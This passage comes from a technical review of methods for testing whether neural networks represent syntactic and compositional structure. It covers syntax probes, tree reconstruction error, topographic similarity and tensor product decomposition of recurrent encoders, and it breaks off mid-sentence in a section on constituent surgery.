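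Hall Maudslay and Cotterell do not conclude that the models lack syntax, since a probe trained on ordinary text can be expected to pick up cues from meaning. The invented words, which the models had never seen in training, may also have disrupted the models themselves. They also caution that lucky guesses are easy, because five words can form only 125 different trees if links have no type or direction, and some of those trees are far more common than others. With types and directions there are over a billion possible trees, which is another advantage of the polar probe.

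Word order turned out to be a bigger problem than meaning. In *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, Hewitt had shown a few sentences in which BERT's vectors for the subject and verb stayed close together despite several nouns between the two words, but he left a full study for later. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) carried one out in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, using 80,000 constructed sentences to test the structural and polar probes on the same three models as before.

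One test varied distance alone by putting adverbs between subject and verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves". The probes' accuracy on the subject-verb link dropped by about 40 percentage points once the two words were three positions apart. The probes also did worse on links deep in the tree. On the deepest links in ordinary text, ten levels down, they did no better than the raw vectors. The predictability of the words made little difference, which suggests that strange content is less of an obstacle than long or deeply nested structure.

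A single noun between the subject and the verb was enough to cause errors. In sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are big", the probe tended to link "are" to "cabinet" as well as to "keys", and it produced more wrong trees than right ones. Errors were more frequent when the intervening noun had the same number as the subject, so that both fitted the verb, and when the verb was ungrammatical. In sentences with nested clauses, such as "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves", the probe did best on the innermost subject and verb, which are the most deeply nested but are next to each other. People also find the outer pairs hard, but they have no trouble with sentences like the first example.

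Even so, the probes recovered links in ordinary text much more accurately than either the raw vectors or a baseline based on word distance, so they do more than link neighbouring words. Diego-Simón and colleagues trace some of the bias to training, because most links in the training sentences join adjacent words. They also consider that the models might store syntax in a curved shape that no single matrix can straighten, or might not represent these structures accurately. BERT made fewer errors with intervening nouns than the other two models, perhaps because its vector for "keys" can also draw on the verb that follows.

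### Do better trees go with better grammar?

If probes reveal the knowledge that models use, models from which probes recover more accurate trees should make fewer grammatical mistakes. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* with 32 open models of up to eight billion parameters. They measured grammatical performance with BLiMP, a benchmark with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. Each pair contains a grammatical sentence and a minimally different ungrammatical one, and a model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

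The structural probe's accuracy explained about 5 per cent of the differences between models, which was not statistically significant. Two other syntax probes explained even less. Among 13 grammatical phenomena, only the agreement of words like "himself" with the noun they refer to showed a significant relationship, and only for two of the three probes. Agarwal and colleagues distrust even that result, because a control probe trained to recover similarities in word meaning predicted performance on irregular word forms.

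Most of the 32 models do well on BLiMP, and such similar scores could hide a real relationship with the probe results. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also examined four difficult sets on which scores varied widely. One contains pairs such as "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina" and the same sentence with "aggravates", where choosing the right verb requires linking it to "prints" and not to "vase". For each sentence, they compared whether the probe found this link with whether the model preferred the right verb. In three of the four sets, the two outcomes matched only 40 to 60 per cent of the time for most models, which a ceiling on scores cannot explain.

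A mismatch between the trees and the task might explain this result. Agarwal and colleagues used the Universal Dependencies format, which attaches the subject of "have alarmed" to "alarmed", although the subject must agree with "have". They dropped such pairs from the sentence-by-sentence test, which left only 236 and 345 of the 1,000 pairs in the two agreement sets, but the trees for the main comparison still included them.

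For 21 of the 32 models, the probe also relies on a vector that the model computes only after choosing a verb. These models read strictly from left to right, so they have to favour "aggravate" or "aggravates" before either word is part of their input. The probe measures the distance to the vector of "aggravate" itself. Such a model could choose the right verb using the vectors of earlier words and then place the verb's vector where the probe measures the wrong distance. The probe would then be a poor guide to how the model chooses, but this would not show that the model chooses without syntax.

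Models may also represent syntax that the trees leave out. Coenen and colleagues had already noticed that links which should all have had squared length 1 varied in BERT from about 1.2 to 2.5 on average, depending on their type. Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, looked for a pattern in such deviations using three kinds of question:

- "What did she see him eat?"
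- "What did she expect him to eat?"
- "What did she think he ate?"

The word for the person eating is one link from the verb in all three trees, but the probe distance between the two words varied. Chen and Chin tested 13 models with up to 27 billion parameters. In all of them, the distance was longer in the "expect" question than in the "see" question, and shorter in the "think" question than in the "see" question. The differences were typically 5 to 20 per cent and appeared in most layers. Chen and Chin explain them by phases, which are units of sentence structure in Noam Chomsky's minimalist theory of syntax.

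The questions also differ in simpler ways, such as the word "to" and the form of the pronoun. To rule these out, Chen and Chin kept a question's words the same and replaced only its main verb's internal vector with one from another kind of question. In 8 of the 13 models, this moved two probe distances in opposite directions, as the theory predicts. This is decent evidence for some further structure, though the other five models did not show the effect and phases may not be the only explanation. It does mean that a model can score lower for departing from a tree format that is itself incomplete.

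### Editing the tree inside a network

Correlations across models cannot establish whether any one model uses its tree. Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, tested this by changing the tree that a probe reads from BERT's vectors. They used ambiguous sentences such as "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling". The missing word is "were" if the woman saw both the boy and the dog, and "was" if she saw only the boy and "the dog" begins a new clause. For each reading, they adjusted the vectors in small steps until the probe's output matched the corresponding tree as closely as possible. They then passed the edited vectors through the remaining layers and recorded BERT's prediction for the missing word.

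Edits based on tree distance shifted BERT's predictions towards the verb that suited the new tree, so BERT seems to use something like tree distance when it fills in words. Edits based on tree depth had little effect. Tucker and colleagues found no evidence that a version of BERT trained to answer questions used the trees to do so, although probes recovered them accurately from its vectors. If it did use them, editing the tree for "The girl saw the boy with the telescope" should change its answer about who had the telescope. Elazar and colleagues had also found, using deletion, that a property can be easy to recover from a network that makes no visible use of it.

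The positive result needs some care because the edits could alter anything in the vectors that helped change the probe's output, including cues from meaning like those the nonsense-word test exposed. Some of the probes were also small networks with two or three layers, which can respond to more than distances in a flat space. And each edit changed the tree for the whole sentence, whereas a test of role-filler structure would replace one word in one role and leave the rest alone.

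### Trees without role vectors

Even if a structural probe recovered every tree perfectly and the network clearly used those trees, this would not show whether the network represents roles. The probe depends only on the lengths of the differences between word vectors. In the random construction that Coenen and colleagues describe, the step from a verb to its subject can point in a new direction in every sentence. The distances still give the right tree, but no single vector represents "subject" across sentences. A TPR needs such a vector because unbinding uses the same operation to recover the subject of every sentence.

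The polar probe's prototypes carry over, which makes them the best candidates for role vectors that this method has produced. But they describe a relation between two word vectors. In the four-word example, "dogs" has the coordinates (1, 0, 0) because it is the subject of "chase", and "wolves" would have the same coordinates in the same role, so the coordinates do not identify the filler. That information is in the rest of the word's vector, which B discards, and the probe cannot show whether the network has multiplied the word by its role or stored the two side by side. Diego-Simón and colleagues also did not test whether adding the subject prototype to another noun would make a model treat it as the subject.

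A transformer has a separate vector for each word, so it can keep track of a word's role by storing the role in that word's vector. A single vector that represents a whole sentence needs another way to keep several fillers and roles apart, and distances between word vectors cannot show how it does this.

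## Tree reconstruction error and topographic similarity

A more direct way to test how a single vector combines its parts is to rebuild a network's vectors from such parts and measure the remaining error. *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning* (Andreas, 2019) turned this into a general score called tree reconstruction error. Topographic similarity, an older and simpler score from Henry Brighton and Simon Kirby's 2006 work on the evolution of language, measures whether similar meanings have similar codes. Here a "code" is either a vector inside a network or a string of symbols that one network sends to another, and both scores work for either kind.

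### How the two scores work

To compute the tree reconstruction error, a researcher needs a derivation for each input, which is a tree showing how basic parts, or primitives, make up that input. The researcher also chooses a composition function, written ∘, which turns two vectors into one, and a distance δ between vectors. Each primitive then gets a vector of its own, unknown at first. The rebuilt vector for a red circle, for instance, is red ∘ circle. An optimiser adjusts the primitive vectors until the rebuilt vectors are as close as possible to the network's own, and the average distance that remains is the score:

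TRE = (1/n) Σ δ(f(x), f̂(x)), where f̂(⟨a, b⟩) = f̂(a) ∘ f̂(b)

Here f(x) is the network's vector for input x, f̂(x) is the rebuilt vector, and n is the number of inputs. An error of 0 means the code follows the composition function exactly.

Topographic similarity needs no composition function. It is the rank correlation (Spearman's ρ) between two sets of distances, those between the inputs' meanings and those between their codes, taken over every pair of inputs. If the inputs are objects with attributes, the distance between two meanings is usually the number of attributes that differ. If the codes are strings, the distance between them is usually edit distance, the number of symbols one must insert, delete or replace to turn one string into the other.

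Suppose a network gives four objects these vectors:

- red circle = (0, 0)
- red square = (0, 1)
- blue circle = (1, 0)
- blue square = (1, 1)

With addition as the composition function, the primitives red = (0, 0), blue = (1, 0), circle = (0, 0) and square = (0, 1) reproduce all four vectors exactly. The table compares this code with two altered versions, and all distances are straight-line distances. One version multiplies the colour coordinate by ten, and the other moves blue square from (1, 1) to (1, 3).

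| Pair | Attributes that differ | First code | Colour × 10 | Blue square at (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle, red square | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue circle, blue square | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Red circle, blue circle | 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Red square, blue square | 1 | 1 | 10 | 2.24 |
| Red circle, blue square | 2 | 1.41 | 10.05 | 3.16 |
| Red square, blue circle | 2 | 1.41 | 10.05 | 1.41 |
| **Topographic similarity** | | 1 | 0.87 | 0.42 |
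| **Tree reconstruction error** | | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

If we stretch the colour coordinate so that blue becomes (10, 0), the structure is still perfectly additive, but topographic similarity falls because a change of colour now moves the vector much further than a change of shape. A real network might well represent one attribute on a larger scale than another, so a score below 1 does not prove that the structure is irregular.

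Moving blue square makes the code non-additive, because an additive code needs the same step from circle to square for both colours, and here the steps are (0, 1) and (0, 3). Whatever vectors the primitives have, the errors on the four objects add up to at least 2, so the lowest possible mean is 0.5. The optimiser can reach this minimum by leaving an error of 0.5 on every object or by putting the whole 2 on blue square, so the error on a single object means little in this case.

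Tree reconstruction error also depends on scale. Doubling every number in a code doubles its error but leaves its topographic similarity unchanged. The errors of two networks whose vectors differ in length are therefore comparable only if the distance measure ignores length. Cosine distance, which Andreas used in some experiments, compares only directions.

### Composition functions that fit any code

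Addition is often too strict as a composition function because it ignores order. Andreas had this problem with messages about pairs of objects, which must distinguish a green square with a blue triangle from a green triangle with a blue square. Andreas therefore used the composition function Aθ + Bθ′, where the optimiser learned the matrices A and B along with the primitives.

Allowing the composition function more freedom soon makes the test worthless. Andreas points out that if every input has its own derivation, some composition function always gives an error of 0, because one can define red ∘ circle as whatever vector the network has for a red circle. Such a function is a lookup table, like the phrase book that Fodor and Pylyshyn contrasted with knowing a language. *Measuring non-trivial compositionality in emergent communication* (Korbak, Zubek and Rączaszek-Leonardi, 2020) reports that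 even codes made of random strings had low errors when the composition function was a small neural network. A low error is therefore evidence only for the particular composition function tested, and only if that function could have given a high error.

A code can also get a low tree reconstruction error by carrying almost no information about the inputs. If a network gives every input the same vector, addition rebuilds that vector perfectly. Andreas trained 100 pairs of networks in which a speaker described two objects and a listener had to identify them. Codes with lower errors tended to earn lower rewards (the correlation between error and reward was 0.57), largely because some speakers sent the same message whatever they saw. An image classifier also had a low error early in training, when its vectors hardly distinguished between inputs. Topographic similarity is undefined for a constant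 code, so such a code at least can't get a perfect score. With tree reconstruction error, one has to check separately that the code carries information about the inputs.

### Regular codes that score badly

Korbak and colleagues address a different kind of triviality. They call a code trivially compositional if the meaning of a whole is the overlap of the meanings of its parts. For example, a blue circle is anything that is both blue and a circle. Much of language doesn't work this way. A good cook may not be a good person, and the biggest apple may be smaller than many other things.

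They designed nine codes for colours and shapes, one trivially compositional, six compositional in less trivial ways and two with no system, and scored them with seven measures. The trivial code scored well on both tree reconstruction error and topographic similarity, so a good score on either shows no more than trivial compositionality. Only the simplest of the six less trivial codes, such as one with a symbol for "not", scored well on topographic similarity. Tree reconstruction error, with learned matrices as above, was the only measure on which all six scored well.

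A small version of one of their codes shows what goes wrong. The colours are red = 0 and blue = 1, and the shapes are circle = 0 and square = 1. The first symbol is colour minus shape plus 1, and the second is colour plus shape. Red circle is then 10, red square 01, blue circle 21 and blue square 12. Objects that differ in one attribute are two edits apart, while objects that differ in both are only one edit apart, so topographic similarity is −1, the lowest possible score. Yet the code is additive if we read the symbols as numbers, since changing red to blue adds (1, 1) and changing circle to square adds (−1, 1). With straight-line distance, the score would be 1. Topographic similarity therefore depends on the choice of distance as much as tree reconstruction error depends on the choice of composition function.

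A compositional language can also have low topographic similarity if it has free word order, synonyms or words with several meanings, as *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025) notes in comparing languages that people and language models develop in a communication game. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) makes the same criticism and offers separate measures of such variation. Even a perfectly compositional code can score below 1 under edit distance. For example, "abc" and "bca" differ in all three positions but are only two edits apart, because one can delete the "a" and add it at the end. *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization in a Referential Game* (2026) therefore reports each score as a fraction of what a perfect code would get on the same objects.

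A newer approach is to search messages for their smallest meaningful pieces. *Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language* (2025) applies this to codes invented by networks. Each piece tended to have a single meaning, which suggests a fair amount of compositionality, but the size of the pieces had no obvious correlation with topographic similarity.

### Measuring structure by compression

A lookup table is a poor explanation because it is so long. Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality*, built a definition on this idea. It uses Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. If Z is a set of vectors and W is a set of "sentences" made of discrete symbols, one for each vector, then the compositionality of Z is:

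C(Z) = K(Z) / K(Z|W) = K(Z) / (K(f) + K(Z|W, f))

The function f turns sentences into vectors, and the last term measures the information needed to correct its errors. The sentences and f are chosen to give the shortest total description of Z, so nobody has to supply the parts in advance. A lookup table for four-word sentences with a vocabulary of ten needs 10,000 entries. If each word has its own vector and f joins them, ten entries and a short instruction are enough. The lookup table scores badly because K(f) is large, and a constant code scores badly because K(Z) is small.

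The score gave more sensible results than topographic similarity on artificial codes whose complexity Elmoznino and colleagues could calculate. As vectors of a fixed size depended on more words, for instance, the score rose and topographic similarity fell. The score is hard to apply to a trained network because no program can compute K exactly and searching for the best sentences is very difficult. They estimated only an easier version, in which the sentences are given. They used this version to compare English image captions with machine translations into four other languages, taking the vectors from a multilingual language model. Assuming that the five languages are equally expressive, their scores were roughly equal. Topographic similarity was near zero for most of them and −0.2 for Japanese, which is an implausible measure of how compositional Japanese is.

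*Defining and Generating Compositional Structure* (Elmoznino, Kasetty et al., 2026) instead measures how much new structure appears when parts are combined. Let m be the best short model of an object, the part of its description that captures its regularities. The new structure in a whole x with parts a and b is K(mₓ | mₐ, m_b), the length of the shortest program that produces the model of the whole from the models of the parts. Suppose two pieces of software each contain the same block of code once. Turning the block into a reusable function doesn't shorten either piece alone, but it shortens the two together, so the function counts as new structure. Combining two unrelated programs creates almost no new structure.

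Someone applying this definition must still decide where to divide the object, because Elmoznino and colleagues leave open how to find its natural divisions. They tested the definition by searching for strings and images with high scores, and the strings they found contained repeated patterns nested inside one another. The definition is a promising account of what makes an object compositional, but testing a network for roles and fillers also requires a hypothesis about how the network's vectors encode them.

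### Does topographic similarity predict generalisation?

If a code has reusable parts, a network should be able to use it for combinations that were not in its training data. *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov et al., 2020) tested this with pairs of networks that developed their own codes. A sender received an object with two to four attributes and produced a string of symbols, from which a receiver had to reconstruct the object. Each pair was trained on 90 per cent of the possible objects and tested on the rest. Accuracy on new objects correlated significantly in only 4 of 141 settings with any of three measures of compositionality, including topographic similarity. Chance would produce about that many with three measures and a significance threshold of one per cent. In one setting, codes that worked for over 98 per cent of new objects had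 topographic similarities anywhere from 0.11 to 0.64.

The 141 separate tests were not very sensitive, because most settings had at most ten runs, and with ten runs a correlation must be about 0.8 to pass that threshold. The spread from 0.11 to 0.64 is harder to dismiss, and it shows that a network can handle new combinations using a code that looks quite disorderly.

*Emergent Communication* (Rita, Pietquin and colleagues, 2022) reports a very different result from a similar game. The objects had six attributes with ten values each, giving a million possible objects, and the networks trained on only 4,000. In the usual set-up, the listener overfitted (adapted too closely to the training objects). Accuracy on new objects was 0.58 and topographic similarity was 0.22. When the researchers retrained the listener after each change to the speaker and stopped before it overfitted, these rose to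 0.95 and 0.39. The two measures correlated strongly across different amounts of listener training. *On the Correspondence between Compositionality and Imitation in Emergent Neural Communication* (Cheng, Rita and Poibeau, 2023) also reports a correlation, of about 0.8 across 30 pairs of networks, again with a million objects and about 5,000 for training.

Rita and colleagues suggest that the earlier study missed the correlation because ordinary training produces codes with a narrow range of scores. This doesn't fit the figures very well, because the range in the earlier study was wide in at least one setting, while the codes of Cheng and colleagues scored only from 0.26 to 0.43 and still showed the correlation. A more likely reason is the share of possible combinations that the networks saw in training. When a network has seen 90 per cent of them, almost any code may be good enough for the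 rest, but a network that has seen half a per cent needs regularities that also apply to the combinations it hasn't seen.

Auersperger and Pecina (2022), in *Defending Compositionality in Emergent Languages*, provide some support for this. They reused one of the earlier settings, two attributes with 100 values each, but included one value in only three training examples. The original type of network got 91 per cent of ordinary new objects right, but almost none of those with the rare value. A type with an attention mechanism got 98 and 42 per cent right, and its codes had higher topographic similarity (0.83 against 0.53). Every run that succeeded on the rare value scored high on topographic similarity or on a related measure of whether each position in a message refers to one attribute. But many high-scoring runs failed, and since the two types of network differed in design, the design may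 have improved both the codes and the generalisation.

The benefit also depends on the task. Kharitonov and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality*, showed that a non-compositional code can generalise as well as or better than a compositional one. Auersperger and Pecina explain that this can happen when the receiver must output an arbitrarily scrambled version of the input, because the receiver only has to copy a message that is already scrambled in the same way.

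The correlation disappeared when Rita and colleagues repeated their experiment on photographs of faces and everyday objects. Preventing overfitting again helped, raising accuracy on new faces from 0.39 to 0.69 when the networks trained on a hundredth of the data, but topographic similarity did not rise with accuracy. The distance between two images is much harder to define than the number of attributes that differ between two objects, and the chosen distance might miss ways in which a code is orderly. Topographic similarity is therefore a reasonable predictor of generalisation when the inputs are lists of attributes and training covers few of the combinations, but there is little reason to trust it for photographs or ordinary sentences.

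### Phrase vectors in language models

In *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?*, Liu and Neubig (2022) adapted tree reconstruction error to ordinary language, testing BERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. They tried to predict the vector of each of 823,000 phrases, which linguists had divided into parts, from the vectors of its two immediate parts. Unlike Andreas, they took the parts' vectors from the model itself, so they had to learn only the composition function.

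A very simple function usually worked best. It multiplies each part's vector by a fixed number, adds the results and then adds a constant vector β. For BERT, the prediction for "green eggs and ham" was:

12 × "green eggs" + 20 × "and ham" + β

The simple function generally did better than plain addition and a small neural network. Its predictions were very close to the true vectors, but almost all vectors in these models point in similar directions, so even a wrong phrase would look close. Liu and Neubig corrected for this by measuring how much closer each prediction was to the right phrase than to a random one, and the simple function still did best in most cases.

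Liu and Neubig expected idioms to be harder to predict, since people can't work out the meaning of "gravy train" from "gravy" and "train". Andreas had found some evidence of this in simpler word vectors, where the error correlated at −0.34 with people's ratings of how compositional a phrase is. Phrases like "lip service" and "nest egg" had the largest errors. But people also tend to rate common phrases as more compositional, so Liu and Neubig matched each idiom with ordinary phrases of similar frequency and grammar. The correlations with human ratings then ranged from −0.05 to 0.19. The best model had a larger error on the idiom than on its matched phrase only 60 per cent of the time.

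Liu and Neubig take this as a sign that the models do not properly distinguish idioms from other phrases. The result is weaker evidence about how the models build their vectors, because a model could build the vector for "gravy train" from its two words in the usual way and compute the phrase's meaning elsewhere.

The simple function records some order because it weights the left and right parts differently, so "dog house" and "house dog" get different representations. As a tensor product representation, though, it has only a single number for each role, such as 12 or 20. Two numbers cannot be linearly independent, so no unbinding operation can recover the left part while cancelling the right. Tensor product decomposition also reconstructs representations with one fixed composition function, but it gives each role a vector, which makes unbinding possible.

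## Tensor product decomposition of recurrent encoders

Tensor product decomposition also tests whether the network still works when the rebuilt vectors replace its own. *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations* (McCoy, Linzen and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method for recurrent neural networks, which typically read a sequence one element at a time and update a single vector after each one. In the paper's main experiments, an encoder read a list of digits, and a decoder produced the output from the encoder's final vector alone.

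### Fitting a TPR and substituting it

The procedure has five steps:

1. Train the target network on its task and record the encoder's vector for each list.
2. Choose a role scheme, such as left-to-right position.
3. Give each digit and each role a vector of adjustable numbers. For each list, build the TPR, write its rows end to end as one long vector, and multiply this by an adjustable matrix M.
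4. Adjust the digit vectors, the role vectors and M to minimise the squared difference between the result and the encoder's own vector.
5. For lists that played no part in the fitting, feed the fitted vectors to the target network's decoder, with no further training of either.

Substitution accuracy is the share of lists for which the decoder then produces the entire output correctly. Andreas's tree reconstruction error also rebuilds whole vectors, but it measures a distance, and it is hard to say how small that distance has to be. Substitution accuracy instead tests whether the decoder's output is correct, which may depend more on which numbers in the vector are wrong than on the size of the error.

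A probe recovers one property, such as the first digit, and can ignore the rest of the vector. A decomposition has to produce the whole vector from the digits and roles, so if it omits anything the decoder needs, the output will be wrong. The decoder is also part of the target network, so its accuracy cannot come from extra training, as a probe's can.

The fits depend on the final matrix M, which was not part of Smolensky's original proposal. The encoder's vectors had 60 numbers, so without M the sizes of the digit and role vectors had to multiply to exactly 60. McCoy and colleagues tried all twelve combinations on a network that reversed lists, and none had a substitution accuracy above 0.001. With M, the best combination reached 0.99. The network's vectors therefore had the predicted structure only after a linear transformation.

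The best combination had ten numbers for each digit and six for each role. Accuracy fell to 0.67 with five numbers per role and to 0.37 with four. One would expect these drops if the network distinguished six positions, since six role vectors cannot be linearly independent with fewer than six numbers each.

### Six ways to assign roles

For the list 3116, the role schemes that McCoy and colleagues compared assign these roles:

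| Digit | Left-to-right | Right-to-left | Bidirectional | Neighbours | Tree position | Bag of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | first | fourth-to-last | (0, 3) | start_1 | L | same |
| 1 | second | third-to-last | (1, 2) | 3_1 | RLL | same |
| 1 | third | second-to-last | (2, 1) | 1_6 | RLR | same |
| 6 | fourth | last | (3, 0) | 1_end | RR | same |

A digit's bidirectional role is the number of digits before it and the number after it. In the neighbours scheme (psychologists call its roles Wickelroles), the role is the pair of digits on either side, so the second 1 has the role "between 1 and 6". Tree positions come from a fixed rule that repeatedly joins the smallest digit to the one on its right, which groups this list as [3 [[1 1] 6]]. The role RLL means right, left, left from the top of the tree. A bag of words gives every digit the same role and records only which digits occur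 and how often, so it corresponds to the hypothesis that the vector has no structure.

### Networks that copy digits

McCoy and colleagues trained networks to copy lists of one to six digits, using 40,000 lists for training and 5,000 for testing. The one-directional network read from left to right. The bidirectional network combined two recurrent networks that started from opposite ends, and the tree network joined digits in the order of the tree described above, which it received along with the list. All the figures are averages over five training runs:

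| Network | Its own accuracy | Left-to-right | Right-to-left | Bidirectional | Neighbours | Tree | Bag of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-directional | 0.999 | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Bidirectional | 0.834 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Tree | 0.989 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.96 | 0.01 |

McCoy and colleagues had expected each network's roles to match its design. This was true of the tree network, for which only tree roles worked. The result for the one-directional network was partly unexpected, because bidirectional roles fitted it better than left-to-right ones. They call its roles "mildly bidirectional" because ignoring a digit's distance from the end of the list reduces accuracy only slightly.

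No scheme fitted the bidirectional network. This may be partly because the network had no robust way of encoding order, as it copied only 83 per cent of lists correctly. Weak encoding can't fully explain the poor fit, because when McCoy and colleagues paired a one-directional encoder with a bidirectional decoder, the network copied 95 per cent of lists correctly, yet the best scheme reached only 0.40. That network must encode order somehow, and it may use roles that nobody tried or a code that isn't a TPR.

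These mixed pairings also showed that the decoder influenced the roles more than the encoder did. With a one-directional encoder and a tree decoder, tree roles scored 0.88 and no other scheme scored above 0.11. With a tree encoder and a one-directional decoder, bidirectional roles scored 0.87 and tree roles 0.53. This makes sense, because training shapes the encoder's vectors only through what the decoder does with them.

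The task also affected which roles fit best. For one-directional networks that reversed their lists, right-to-left roles scored 0.99 and left-to-right roles 0.06. Another task was to take digits alternately from the two ends, turning 4, 3, 6, 5, 1, 3 into 4, 3, 3, 1, 6, 5. Bidirectional roles scored 0.99 on this task, while neither single direction scored above 0.27. For sorting, where the original order is irrelevant, a bag of words scored 0.89 and no scheme did much better. So the method can also detect when a network has discarded order, which is a useful check on the positive results.

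In 2026, McCoy and colleagues repeated the copying, reversing and alternating tasks with letters. Bidirectional roles averaged at least 0.97 accuracy for every type of network they tried, including transformers.

### Sentence vectors close to a bag of words

The digit networks' tasks required them to encode order. To test whether networks trained on ordinary sentences also encode it, McCoy and colleagues decomposed the vectors of four existing sentence encoders. InferSent and SPINN were trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, Skip-thought to predict neighbouring sentences, and a Stanford model to rate the sentiment of film reviews. SPINN and the Stanford model built their vectors along a syntax tree.

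None of these encoders has a decoder that repeats its sentence, so the researchers trained classifiers on the original vectors and measured how often a classifier gave the same answer for the fitted vector. On three tasks (rating sentiment, recognising paraphrases and scoring similarity), a bag of words did about as well as any structured scheme. The fourth task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and here some differences appeared:

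| Encoder | Best structured scheme | Bag of words |
|---|---|---|
| InferSent | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| SPINN | 0.76 (tree) | 0.58 |
| Stanford sentiment model | 0.67 (tree) | 0.49 |
| Skip-thought | 0.37 | 0.37 |

Skip-thought differs from the others. A classifier answered 73 per cent of the questions correctly using Skip-thought's own vectors, but only about 35 per cent using the fitted vectors, which is close to guessing among three answers. A bag of words did no worse than the other schemes only because all of them failed.

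For the other three encoders, McCoy and colleagues conjecture that the vectors are a bag of words plus some incomplete information about structure. They tested this with analogies between sentences, such as:

"I see now" − "I see" = "you know now" − "you know"

With left-to-right roles, both sides reduce to "now" in third place, so the equation should hold. With right-to-left roles it should fail, because removing "now" changes the role of every other word. In all four encoders, analogies that disregard position held less well than those that respect it, whereas both kinds would hold equally well if the vectors were purely bags of words. On a scale where 1 is the average distance between two of the sentences, InferSent's average gap between the two sides was 0.40 for analogies that only a bag of words predicts and 0.29 for those that bidirectional roles predict. The encoders were thus somewhat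 sensitive to word order, even though most of each vector could be accounted for without it.

This is probably because their training rarely required more. A model that ignores word order can do well at judging whether one sentence follows from another, so an encoder trained on that task gains little from encoding structure, much like the network that sorted digits. We can infer little from these results about current language models, which have to predict every next word and often need to know the order of earlier ones to do so.

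### A network that finds its own roles

When every scheme fails, as with the bidirectional network, the network may lack structure or the researchers may not have had the right hypothesis. *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks* (Soulos, McCoy and colleagues, 2020) addresses this by replacing the hand-made scheme with a role learner. This second recurrent network reads the input and gives each word weights over 50 role vectors, and the word's role is the weighted average of those vectors. Training minimises the same squared error as before, plus a penalty that pushes the weights towards a single role for each word and a single word for each role.

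Soulos and colleagues first tested the method on encoders they had built as TPRs, so they knew the true roles. The method recovered left-to-right roles perfectly. With tree roles, the learned roles matched the true ones less exactly, but substitution accuracy was 98.58 per cent, compared with 98.62 per cent for the network itself.

They then turned to SCAN, an artificial task in which a network translates commands into actions. "Jump opposite left" means turn left twice and jump, and "jump around left" means turn left and jump, four times over. Commands can include "twice" or "thrice", and "and" or "after" can join two of them, with "after" reversing the order in which the actions happen. The target network was a standard recurrent encoder and decoder with a vector of 100 numbers between them, and it translated 98.47 per cent of the test commands correctly. The substitution accuracies were:

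| Roles | Substitution accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Learned, weighted averages allowed | 94.83 |
| Learned, refitted with one role per word | 92.44 |
| Neighbours | 44.00 |
| Bidirectional | 10.72 |
| Right-to-left | 6.96 |
| Left-to-right | 6.68 |
| Bag of words | 4.52 |
| Tree position | 4.31 |

Someone using only the hand-made schemes might have concluded that this network's vectors were not TPRs. But the role learner is far more flexible than any fixed scheme. It reads the whole command before assigning roles, so a weighted average of 50 vectors could in principle carry many kinds of information about the other words. Tree reconstruction error raises the same concern, because a flexible enough composition function fits anything. The second row of the table is the best evidence against this concern, because a word that must take one role from a short list can carry little extra information.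 The learner used only 16 of its 50 roles.

Soulos and colleagues also worked out what the roles meant. Role 30 belonged to the word "and" and to nothing else. Role 17 appeared only in commands with "after", usually on the word "after" itself. A decoder could therefore find out from these two roles whether the command had one part or two, and whether to reverse them. Most other roles marked positions within a part. "Jump around left after walk thrice", for instance, came out as:

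- jump: role 11
- around: role 36
- left: role 8, the last word before "after"
- after: role 17
- walk: role 4
- thrice: role 46, the last word of the command

Marking the last word makes sense in this task, since "twice" and "thrice" always come last if they occur at all.

The researchers used such patterns to write an algorithm by hand, with 47 rules such as "the last word before 'after' has role 8". They based it on the training commands alone, but it matched the learner's roles for every word in 98.7 per cent of commands, and it did equally well on the test commands. The full set of commands contains 151,688 words, so in the worst case describing the roles might have required a separate rule for each word.

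The rules are still much less tidy than "subject" and "object". Role 46 marks the last word after "after", but also the action word in a short command such as "jump left". The word "after" itself has role 17 in some commands and role 43 in others, depending on the words that follow it. A word's role can therefore depend on the other fillers in the command, although much of the appeal of the role-filler idea is that it keeps roles and fillers separate. Soulos and colleagues suggest that this untidiness may explain why such networks often fail on SCAN commands that differ systematically from those in training. This network may fail on such commands too, despite its accuracy of 98.47 per cent, because its test commands came from a random split. A TPR can evidently fit a network's vectors well even when the network lacks the general competence that Fodor and Pylyshyn called systematicity.

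When they applied the role learner to the four sentence encoders, it had the lowest error for all but Skip-thought. Its improvement over a bag of words was small for InferSent (an error of 4.05 × 10⁻⁴ against 4.34 × 10⁻⁴) and larger for the Stanford model (5.58 × 10⁻³ against 9.38 × 10⁻³). They reported no evidence that these encoders relied on compositional structure. This seems too cautious for the Stanford model, since tree roles had also fitted it clearly better than a bag of words in the earlier work.

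### Constituent surgery

Substitution replaces the whole vector at once, so it does not show whether each word's contribution works separately. Soulos and colleagues tested this with constituent surgery, in which they edited the network's own vector. In a simple example from their talk slides, they start with the vector for "jump twice", subtract the fitted vector for "jump" in its role and add the one for "run" in the same role. The decoder should then produce two runs instead of two jumps.

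"Jump opposite left" is more complicated. To turn it into "jump around left", one has to replace "opposite", but under the 47 rules this changes the roles as well. "Opposite" has role 2 and is followed by "left" in role 26, while "around" has role 3 and is followed by "left" in role 22. The researchers updated any roles that changed, so the edit is:

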